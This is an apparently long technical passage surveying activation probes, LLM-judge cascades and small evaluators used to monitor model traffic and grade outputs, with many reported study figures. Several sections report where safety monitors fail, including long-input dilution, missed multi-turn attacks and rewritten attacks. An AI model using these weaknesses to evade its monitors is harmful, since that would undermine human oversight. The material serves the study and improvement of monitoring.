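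Mean pooling, which averages scores over all tokens, can miss a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token in a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 8, and every other token scores −2. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 3 and the probe gives a probability of 95%. In a 10,000-token prompt containing the same passage, the average is −1.9 and the probability is 13%.

Taking the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but a single misleading token can set off an alarm. Other methods fall between averaging all the scores and taking the highest. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. A rolling-mean probe averages the scores over short windows and takes the highest average.

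### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes work outside their training data. The probes were meant to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. The researchers trained them on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, using only synthetic examples from GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts and tool use, with equal numbers of high- and low-stakes items.

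The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes needed about a million times less computation, not counting the computation that produces the activations. Attention probes did best on the development data, with simple averaging close behind, while probes that used only the last token did poorly.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes items, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one item in 10,000 were high-stakes, the probe would produce 43 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million items. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user. The test was easier than live traffic in one respect, because the researchers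 had removed items whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

Single words caused some false alarms. The probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe will run to its training data improved the results, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The language models received no extra training, so this comparison favours the probe.

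### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of computer code. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed and how often it raised false alarms.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, short security questions |
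|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe using highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 17.5% |
| Attention probe in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
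| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack, as expected, because averaging over many tokens dilutes the signal from the harmful ones. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, despite being trained without any long prompts. Training on long prompts had a similar effect but cost 22 times as much, because their activations do not fit into the processors' memory.

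The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, and it raised fewer than half as many false alarms as Gemini 2.5 Flash on legitimate security questions. It did worse on ordinary short prompts, flagging 0.7% of them against 0.3% for Flash. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns (Flash missed 14%) and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten (Flash missed 21%). Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to the Flash and Pro classifiers. That is fair overall, since their combined error score gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, but the probe did much better than Flash on some kinds of input and much worse on others. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

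### A probe trained on a million labels

More training data can improve a probe well beyond these results, at least on familiar material. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. It was trained on over a million labels, each for a single request, action or explanation instead of a whole conversation. This teaches the probe to respond to the harmful part and not to flag refusals.

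The researchers tested the probe on 6,282 transcripts, with the threshold set on separate data so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless ones. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large open model prompted with the same policy, caught 72.7%. Part of this lead may come from the labels, because the probe was trained to reproduce labels from the same language-model procedure that labelled the test data. That procedure used several calls per passage, whereas Kimi K3 had one call per passage and was not trained on the procedure's labels.

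On isolated requests from an outside test set, a stricter threshold gave the following results.

| | Harmful requests caught (of 1,000) | Harmless requests flagged (of 750) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 0.13% |

If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.3% of the probe's alarms would be real at these rates, compared with 4% of Kimi K3's. The 4% figure is very uncertain because Kimi K3's false alarm rate is based on a single flagged request. But two other language models also raised far fewer false alarms than the probe.

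Alfano and colleagues also ran the monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of them and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the language models judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token. Even a monitor that flagged none of these sessions could have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.12%, so a test of this size can't confirm a rate as low as the 0.1% in the example above.

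The probe added a small overhead. With 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors, Beam's output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Putting the probe on a fifth processor reduced the output loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

There is less evidence on how probes compare with small text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and that they required negligible compute. The two also seemed to pick up different signals, so combining them could work better than using either alone.

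### What the operator gives up

A guard classifier or probe needs new labels when the policy changes, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy and needs only the new text. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, and where there are too few examples to train on. A large model can supply the labels, as it did for Beam's probe, which moves much of the large model's computation from monitoring to training. Developers must also decide in advance which harms to look for, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that an overlooked risk leaves a blind spot.

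A probe also needs access to the monitored model's internals. A company that uses a model through an online service usually receives only text. It could run an open model over the same text and train a probe on that model's activations, but paying to process every message with the open model would cancel most of the saving. The developer of the monitored model has access to its internals, but must retrain the probes when it replaces the model, because the new model represents text with different activations. A guard classifier can stay in place because it takes text as its input.

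Even with access to a model's activations, an operator needs suitable software to run probes. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, notes that existing tools for reading activations are made for offline research and do not run inside the engines that handle live traffic. Khatri's open-source library adds this ability to vLLM, a widely used engine. A probe can run before each new token, so that it can stop a reply midway, or work alongside the model without delaying it. An operator may need many probes at once, since each usually detects one kind of harm. *GateWatch* (2026) introduces a compact design for this purpose, which its developers stress-tested with 1,000 probes running together.

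## The case for cheap checks first and a large model for doubtful cases

A rule or small model does not have to judge every case well if a large model takes over the cases it handles badly. In the hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues built for mathematics, a rule checks each answer first, and a model rechecks only the answers the rule rejects. The rule's acceptances stand because they are almost always right.

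Confidence-based escalation works for any cheap evaluator that returns a confidence score with its verdict. Verdicts with scores above a threshold are final, and the remaining cases go to a large model.

A third design uses code for some criteria and a model for the rest. If the task is to summarise a report in three paragraphs and under 200 words, code can count the paragraphs and words while a model judges whether the summary is accurate. The main benefit is accuracy, since code counts words exactly, and explicit constraints of this kind were the weakest category for the LLM judges that Lail and Markham tested. Moving four of ten criteria to code also removes four model calls if the model marks each criterion in a separate call, but only shortens the call if it marks the whole rubric at once.

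Handing part of a task to code does not always help. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On 150 multiple-choice replies, JEV agreed with the labels 91.3% of the time when it compared each reply with the reference itself, but 86.0% when it only extracted the chosen option and code made the comparison. GPT-4.1 mini scored 87.3% both ways. JEV's drop could be chance in a sample this small, but neither model improved when code made the comparison.

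### Cost and accuracy of a cascade

Every item goes through the cheap evaluator, and some also go to the large judge, so

cost per item = cheap cost + escalated share × large cost.

If the cheap evaluator costs 1 per item, the large judge costs 50 and the cascade escalates 35% of items, the average cost is 1 + 0.35 × 50 = 18.5 per item, or 37% of the large judge's cost. The saving is smaller when the two prices are closer. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a similar formula, with prices of $0.000195 for a cheap call and $0.00156 for a strong one. At that one-to-eight ratio, escalating 35% of items would cost 47.5% as much as using the strong judge for everything.

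The accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = kept share × cheap evaluator's accuracy on kept cases + escalated share × large judge's accuracy on escalated cases.

With 90% accuracy on the kept cases and 72% on the escalated ones, the total is 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.72, or 83.7%. The large judge alone would give the same verdicts on the escalated cases, so the two systems differ only on the kept ones:

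cascade's advantage = kept share × (cheap accuracy on kept cases − large accuracy on kept cases).

The cascade is therefore more accurate than the large judge alone only if the cheap evaluator is more accurate than the large judge on the cases it keeps. If the large judge would get 93% of those cases right, it would score 85.7% overall, and the cascade would be 2 points less accurate but cost 63% less. If the large judge would get only 88% of them right, it would score 82.4% overall, and the cascade would be both cheaper and more accurate.

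Li, Miao and colleagues provide real figures for this comparison, from 4,850 judgements about which of two responses is better or whether evidence supports an answer. The table splits these judgements at a JEV confidence of 0.9.

| JEV's confidence | Share of items | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 77% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 23% | 67.7% | 75.0% |

On these figures, JEV alone scores 88.5%, GPT-6 alone scores 90.0%, and a cascade that sends the bottom row to GPT-6 scores 90.2%. The cascade's lead over GPT-6 comes entirely from the top row, where JEV scores 0.3 points higher. That row holds 77% of the response pairs. The lead may overstate the cascade's advantage, because JEV judged each pair in both orders and GPT-6 judged it in only one.

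### Rechecking one kind of verdict

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the hybrid verifier's recall was about 3 points higher than the rule's, and its precision stayed above 98%. This gain is consistent with the separate results for the rule and the model. Hugging Face's Math-Verify wrongly rejected about 7% of correct answers on average. A general model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 49% of those wrongly rejected answers, recovering about 3.4 points of recall. A verifier of the same size fine-tuned for the task accepted 86% of them, which would recover about 6 points. However, accuracy on a fixed set is not enough to make a verifier safe as a training reward.

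The combination can also have higher recall than the model alone. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes overthink simple, correct answers and reject them. The rule accepts such answers before they reach the model.

In safety monitoring, the large model usually rechecks the items that the cheap evaluator flags, which raises precision but lowers recall. In the earlier example, the monitor checks a million messages and flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose a large model confirms 90% of the harmful flags and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so precision rises from 8% to 89% and recall falls from 90% to 81%. The 1% may be optimistic, because the large model is more likely to wrongly flag harmless messages that the monitor also flagged than other harmless messages.

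### Escalating when programs disagree

PAJAMA, the committee of small programs described in *Codifying the Judge*, sends a pair of responses to a language model when its weighted vote gives them similar probabilities. The study combined the programs with 20 language models of up to 14 billion parameters and varied the share of pairs sent to the model. *Codifying the Judge* reports that accuracy peaks for most of the smaller models when they receive 32% to 42% of pairs, but in its full results this is true of five of the 20. The programs alone scored 78%.

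| Models | Accuracy alone | Escalated share with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weakest | 48–71% | 3–13% |
| 5 in the middle | 75–82% | 32–42% |
| 8 strongest | 84–88% | 100% |

This pattern follows from the derivation above. A model about as accurate as the programs overall tends to be less accurate than they are on the pairs where their vote is clear, so the combination is more accurate than either alone. With OLMo-2 7B judging 32% of the pairs, for instance, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.0% for the model alone, and the combination was 2.9 times as fast. A much stronger model is more accurate even on the clear pairs, so leaving those to the programs lowers accuracy somewhat. The gain in speed may still justify the loss. When Gemma-3 12B judged only about half the pairs, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.2% and speed nearly doubled.

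Choosing a better model can matter more than adding a cascade. The most accurate combination in the middle group used OLMo-3 7B and scored 82.2% at 36 pairs per second. Gemma-3 4B alone was about 2 points more accurate but about a fifth slower.

PAJAMA's routing is also far from ideal. An ideal router would escalate only the 22% of pairs that the programs get wrong. With Gemma-3 12B as the large judge, this router would score at least 87.4%, because it would be right whenever either the programs or Gemma were right. PAJAMA scored 82.5% when it escalated about 23% of pairs to Gemma, so escalating the wrong pairs lowered its score by at least 4.9 points.

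More training data did not close this gap. The researchers trained a separate classifier to choose which pairs to escalate, using labels marking the programs' errors. With 2,170 examples, the classifier was barely better than random selection, and with 78,930 it only about equalled the programs' own signal. Both the classifier and that signal were better than escalating the pairs with the longest prompts or responses.

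### Probes followed by a language model

A probe suits the first stage of a monitor because it takes almost no compute to run. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts that score below a lower threshold on the probe pass as harmless, those above an upper threshold count as attacks, and Flash classifies the rest. When Flash classified about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error score than either the probe or Flash alone.

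They also report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably describes a setting that escalates about 2% of prompts. Escalating 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as judging every prompt, unless the escalated prompts were unusually short. The saving is large at either rate, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers picked the best settings from the test results.

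McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations nearest the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores instead of letting the model overrule the probe. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, checking 40% of conversations this way worked as well as having the model check all of them. In general, the combination achieved equal performance with a third to half of the compute. Averaging helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests the two make different mistakes. The combination did not improve on the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B.

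Half of the items in that test were high-stakes, so the doubtful ones lay near the median score. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, nearly every message near the median is plainly harmless, and an operator would have to escalate the highest-scoring messages instead.

### Cascades with recent large judges

Li, Miao and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance and tested a JEV cascade on 1,610 new response pairs. The cascade escalated 31% of them to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. JEV adds less than 1% to the fee, so GPT-6's fee per escalated pair must have been about 30% above its average. The simple cost formula therefore gives too low a figure when difficult items are longer or need more reasoning.

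The cascade's savings depended on the material. On RewardBench, it escalated 25% of pairs and cost 27% as much as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it escalated 65% of pairs and closed 94% of the 12-point gap between JEV alone and GPT-6. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, it exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

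Most cheap judges made poor first stages. Li, Miao and colleagues tried eight, looking for a cascade that would cut GPT-6's fee by at least 30% on both RewardBench and JudgeBench without losing more than two points of accuracy on either. Only the cascade that started with JEV met that target.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

An operator still has to choose the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for choosing it that guarantees a minimum level of agreement with people.

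1. The user sets a target, such as 85% agreement, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
2. People label a calibration set, which had 500 pairs in the main tests.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, a program counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it would keep. It then calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate that allows for chance.
4. The program lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this limit goes above 15%.

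For example, if a threshold keeps 200 calibration pairs and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them, the observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold is acceptable. Each judge in the cascade gets its own threshold. If even the last judge's confidence is too low, the cascade gives no verdict, so the guarantee covers only the pairs it judges.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with human preferences. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

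| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, keeping verdicts with a probability of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold set by the upper limit | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The guarantee depends on the allowance for chance, without which the threshold failed in almost half the runs. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, and two cheaper models made the rest.

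The cascade in the table nevertheless cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, because it ran each judge five times with different examples of human preferences and averaged the probabilities to estimate confidence. With one run per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as the single GPT-4 pass and still judged 60.9% of pairs, so the extra runs added very little.

The remaining 37% to 39% of pairs need to be judged another way. Leaving them out of a benchmark would change what it measures, because people also disagreed with each other more often on the pairs the cascade left unjudged.

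*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeated the test on four datasets, again with 500 calibration pairs and a target of 85%. Treating GPT-4's probabilities as accurate never reached the target on two datasets and seldom did on the other two. The cascade reached the target most reliably when a trained estimator supplied the confidence scores.

The mathematics assumes that the calibration pairs resemble the pairs to be judged, and random splits of one dataset ensure this. Jung and colleagues also calibrated on answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another group, and their method still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Both groups came from Chatbot Arena, so this was a fairly mild change.

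Li, Miao and colleagues made a similar allowance for chance when trying to stay within two points of GPT-6's accuracy. With about 100 labels, this allowance reduced the risk of missing that goal from about 45% to 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of material reduced the risk to below 1%.

### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score is calibrated if verdicts with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Many judges are overconfident. In Jung and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's probabilities differed by an average of 22 points from how often it agreed with people. Averaging several runs reduced the difference to about 10 points.

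Using labelled examples to move the threshold can correct for overconfidence, but only if the confidence score tends to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. On 200 general chatbot responses with no reference or source text, JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, while its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would hardly have helped, since that model agreed with the labels only 56.0% of the time.

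Even a useful confidence score misses some errors, which then never reach the large judge. Only 21% of JEV's errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench came with a confidence of at least 0.9, so escalating verdicts below that threshold would catch most of its mistakes. Confident errors were more common when style was misleading. On pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how answers are written, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was.

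### Shared blind spots

Escalating the confident errors may not correct them either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* checked three LLM judges' verdicts on JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, a similar classifier from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

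Some of these errors may be due to faulty labels. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. JEV and the LLM judges also tended to give lower scores than people did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

Whatever their cause, shared errors limit what a cascade can add. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the JEV cascades beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points in the main test, and did worse than it on six of the nine datasets. With judges of the same price class, running them in other ways and even choosing thresholds with hindsight raised the largest gain to only 2.7 points. But on seven of the nine datasets, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

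A large judge can also be less accurate than the model it backs up. On essays by language learners, the Decider matched the human score 47.1% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 29.8%. A cascade from the Decider to Gemini beat Gemini alone by 17.4 points, but the Decider alone did better still (51.0%) when it scored the essays in a different mode.

Li, Miao and colleagues' results also show that JEV and GPT-6 share errors. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, each judge was wrong about 2% of the time, and they were both right or both wrong on all but two items. The shared errors don't matter to an operator who only wants GPT-6's verdicts at a lower price, but finding GPT-6's mistakes requires human reviewers or a second judge that makes different mistakes.

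A pipeline can look for differences between its evaluators by sending a random sample of high-confidence items to the stronger judge. *Who Drifted* does this at a fixed minimum rate and raises the rate as evidence of a change accumulates. It does not rely on the cheap judge's own score to trigger these checks, because that judge may become less accurate without becoming less confident.

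## Whether measured accuracy carries over to new tasks and stronger models

Developers of small evaluators usually argue that their model agrees with the labels on a test set about as often as a large judge does. Critics reply that this does not hold for data unlike the training data. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect a small evaluator to do well on it. The useful evidence comes from tasks, grading formats and graded models that the developers did not prepare the evaluator for.

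### The 2024 case against fine-tuned judges

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges, each of which had come close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its developers' own test set. They ran each judge on the other three judges' test sets, on the multi-turn conversations in MT-bench, and on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the wrong answer looks better, for instance by being longer or more fluent.

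| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) | MT-bench | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Prometheus (13B, or 7B on LLMBar) | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 | 53.2% | 53.0% | 25.0% |
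| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% | 93.5% | 73.1% |

The last column, a simple average of four adversarial sets, shows the most damaging result. All four judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned to prefer the answer that looked better. Changing the grading format also greatly reduced accuracy. Prometheus normally scores one answer at a time, and its figures on the other judges' tests come from scoring both answers and comparing the scores. When it had to choose between two answers directly, its accuracy on those tests fell to between 16% and 29%.

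When the format stayed the same, the fine-tuned judges transferred better than the study's conclusion suggests. Auto-J did better on PandaLM's test than PandaLM itself, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM. GPT-4 also had an advantage on the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests because it had produced their labels. On the two tests with human labels, GPT-4 beat the best fine-tuned judge by only 3 to 4 points.

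The fine-tuned judges often failed to follow new instructions. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format. Telling Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors or toxic language hardly changed its accuracy. Huang, Qu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had destroyed the judges' general ability to follow instructions, but in their own results on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, naming the criterion raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. Worked examples in the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test by 27 points, but they also lowered GPT-4's by 11, so that problem is not unique to fine-tuned judges.

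To find out what the judges had learned, the researchers trained three new models on each judge's data: a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote its verdict, the same model with a classification output, and DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test, all three scored between 81.3% and 82.4%. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other but only about 0.83 to 0.85 with the labels, so they made largely the same mistakes. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many items were longer than the 512 tokens it can read.

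Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge is in effect a task-specific classifier, not a general substitute for GPT-4. But the same experiment also supports using small evaluators when the task is fixed, because an encoder a twentieth of the size can do the classifying.

### Newer fine-tuned judges

The judges in that study were built on the open models of 2023. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested five later ones: Prometheus 2, Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. The last four are safety filters. They gave the models custom criteria, such as whether a reply could damage a brand's reputation, and compared them with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model with a simple prompt. All five had a lower average F1 score than Qwen, and ShieldGemma performed close to chance. However, Granite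 3 Guardian beat Qwen on four of the six kinds of undesired content. The researchers conclude that such specialized models are useful within their specialty but hard to adapt beyond it.

This agrees with the 2024 result, but the evidence is limited. One person labelled all 534 items, and the eight datasets have between 34 and 113 items each. The baseline, Qwen2.5 7B, was also harder to beat than an arbitrary small general model would have been. It was the only conversational model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass the study's accuracy threshold, which the researchers applied to part of the same data. Prometheus 2 had to give yes-or-no verdicts and work without reference answers, although it had not been trained to do either.

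Feng and colleagues' results were more favourable to fine-tuning. They compared six fine-tuned judges with the same models before fine-tuning, using questions from RewardBench 2 and real user conversations. All the answers to a question came from one model, so they were close in quality. The table shows how often a judge's verdicts on a pair of answers conflicted when the answers swapped places.

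| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Conflicts, base model | Conflicts, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus-7B v2 | Mistral-7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Five of the six became more consistent, so fine-tuning does not always make a judge less reliable on unfamiliar material. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would hardly ever contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found that among thirteen general models, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, none of those models was a fine-tuned judge, and the 2024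 judges failed on this kind of pair.

The base models were also very inconsistent before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, a newer general model with no judge training, gave conflicting verdicts on 38.8% of the same pairs, fewer than any of the six fine-tuned judges. A developer who needs a small pairwise judge may therefore gain more from choosing a newer model than from fine-tuning an old one.

### An encoder with a reference answer

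The best evidence that a small trained evaluator can transfer to new tasks comes from BERT-as-a-Judge, the encoder that compares an answer with a reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on seven benchmarks and tested it on those seven and eight others. Their results, averaged separately for each group, are below.

| Evaluator | Seven training benchmarks | Eight held-out benchmarks |
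|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, fine-tuned on the same data | 93.5% | 89.3% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B, prompted | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B, prompted | 94.4% | 93.7% |

The encoder leads Gemma by 1.3 points on the benchmarks it trained on and trails it by 0.9 on the held-out ones. Some of the measured parity therefore depends on familiar data, as critics say, but the difference here is only about 2 points. Most of the lead comes from one benchmark, SQuAD-v2, and more than half of the deficit comes from another, DROP. The encoder's lead over regular expressions shrinks from about 13 points to 10 on the held-out benchmarks, which is still large. However, these benchmarks are of the same three kinds as the training ones (multiple choice, questions about a passage, and mathematics), and all are in English. The results do not support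 using the encoder to grade summaries or code, which its developers list as future work.

The researchers also left whole families of graded models out of the training data. For each of twelve models, they compared an encoder trained on that model's answers with one that was not, on each kind of task. Accuracy changed by less than a point in 30 of the 36 comparisons, and the largest fall was 3 points.

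They conclude that users can safely apply the encoder to new model families. That is reasonable on average, but accuracy depended much more on which family the encoder was grading than on whether it had trained on that family, which is a bigger problem for rankings. On mathematics, the encoder was only 81% to 84% accurate on answers from the three Ministral-3 models, even after training on them, but at least 91% accurate on answers from the other nine models. A single average would hide this difference.

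### Small judges without training, and programs

A small model can lose accuracy on new tasks even if nobody has trained it to judge. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer and compared their accuracy on mathematics and general reasoning. With a ten-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning, a gap of 37 points. The gap was about 10 points for Phi-4 and the Qwen 3 models. Laddha and colleagues suspect that the Qwen 2.5 models' general training contained a lot of mathematics.

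Part of the larger gap comes from the token limit. When Qwen2.5-7B could reason before answering, its accuracy over all eight benchmarks rose from 77.5% to 86.6%, close to Phi-4's 87.2% in the same setting. Faulty labels on some general benchmarks may explain part of the remaining 10 points. Before rejecting a small judge for a new task, a developer should therefore let it reason before answering and should check a sample of the labels.

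Going from right-or-wrong grading to quality scoring is a larger change of task. Across the 16 judges, accuracy on right-or-wrong grading correlated at 0.84 with agreement with people on news summaries, but at only 0.61 with agreement with larger models on MT-bench conversations. A judge chosen for its accuracy on exam questions will probably do fairly well on summaries and less well on conversations.

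Program judges also depend on familiar data. The system in *Codifying the Judge* builds a new committee of programs for each dataset from that dataset's labelled examples, so its average accuracy of 78% was measured on the same kind of data the committees were fitted to. The reward models trained on the programs' labels test transfer only indirectly, and their results were mixed.

### Rules and stronger models

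A rule can lose accuracy on new answers even though it has no training data, because whoever wrote it had certain answers in mind. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the three mathematics checkers and found that recall fell as the graded models became stronger. Hugging Face's checker had an average recall of 92% for two DeepSeek models that reason at length, well below its recall for weaker models. The researchers attribute the drop to problems that only strong models solve, because the answers are often complicated expressions that the rule fails to recognise.

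A checker penalises a stronger model if it rejects a larger share of that model's correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts no wrong answers, but accepts 96% of one model's correct answers and only 92% of a stronger model's. If the models' true accuracies are 80% and 83%, their reported scores are 76.8% and 76.4%, so the stronger model scores lower.

A trained verifier can lose less recall than a rule as problems get harder. Between the easiest and hardest mathematics sets in the study, the rule's recall fell from 95.1% to 87.7%, while that of general-verifier, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 98.3% to 95.8%. On general science questions, the rule's recall was only 47%. That is a larger loss than the encoder had on any of its held-out benchmarks, although critics of small trained models sometimes treat rules as the safe alternative.

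Stronger models also make pairwise judging harder, because good answers tend to be closer in quality. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave conflicting verdicts on 22.1% of pairs of answers from models of very different ability and 57.3% of pairs from a single capable model. Large judges were also less consistent on the close pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still had far fewer conflicts than Llama-3.1-8B.

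None of these studies tested a small evaluator on answers from a 2026 frontier model. BERT-as-a-Judge used answers from 36 models with at most 70 billion parameters each, and capped the answers at 2,048 tokens. An encoder that has a short reference answer may be about as accurate on a stronger model's answers, but there is much less reason to expect this of a small evaluator that has no reference answer.

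### What labels from a larger model can show

Several of these results depend on labels that a larger model produced, such as Nemotron's in the work of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and GPT-4o's in that of Huang, Zeng and colleagues. People agreed with nearly all of the labels they checked, so the labels are good enough to establish large differences. For example, if a rule rejects half of the answers that GPT-4o accepts, label errors of a few percent cannot explain the gap. The labels are also good enough to test whether a small evaluator can reproduce the larger model's verdicts at a lower price.

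Accuracy scores measured against a labeller's labels cannot show that the small evaluator is better than the labeller. The labeller scores 100% by definition, and every disagreement counts as the small evaluator's mistake, even when the small evaluator is right.

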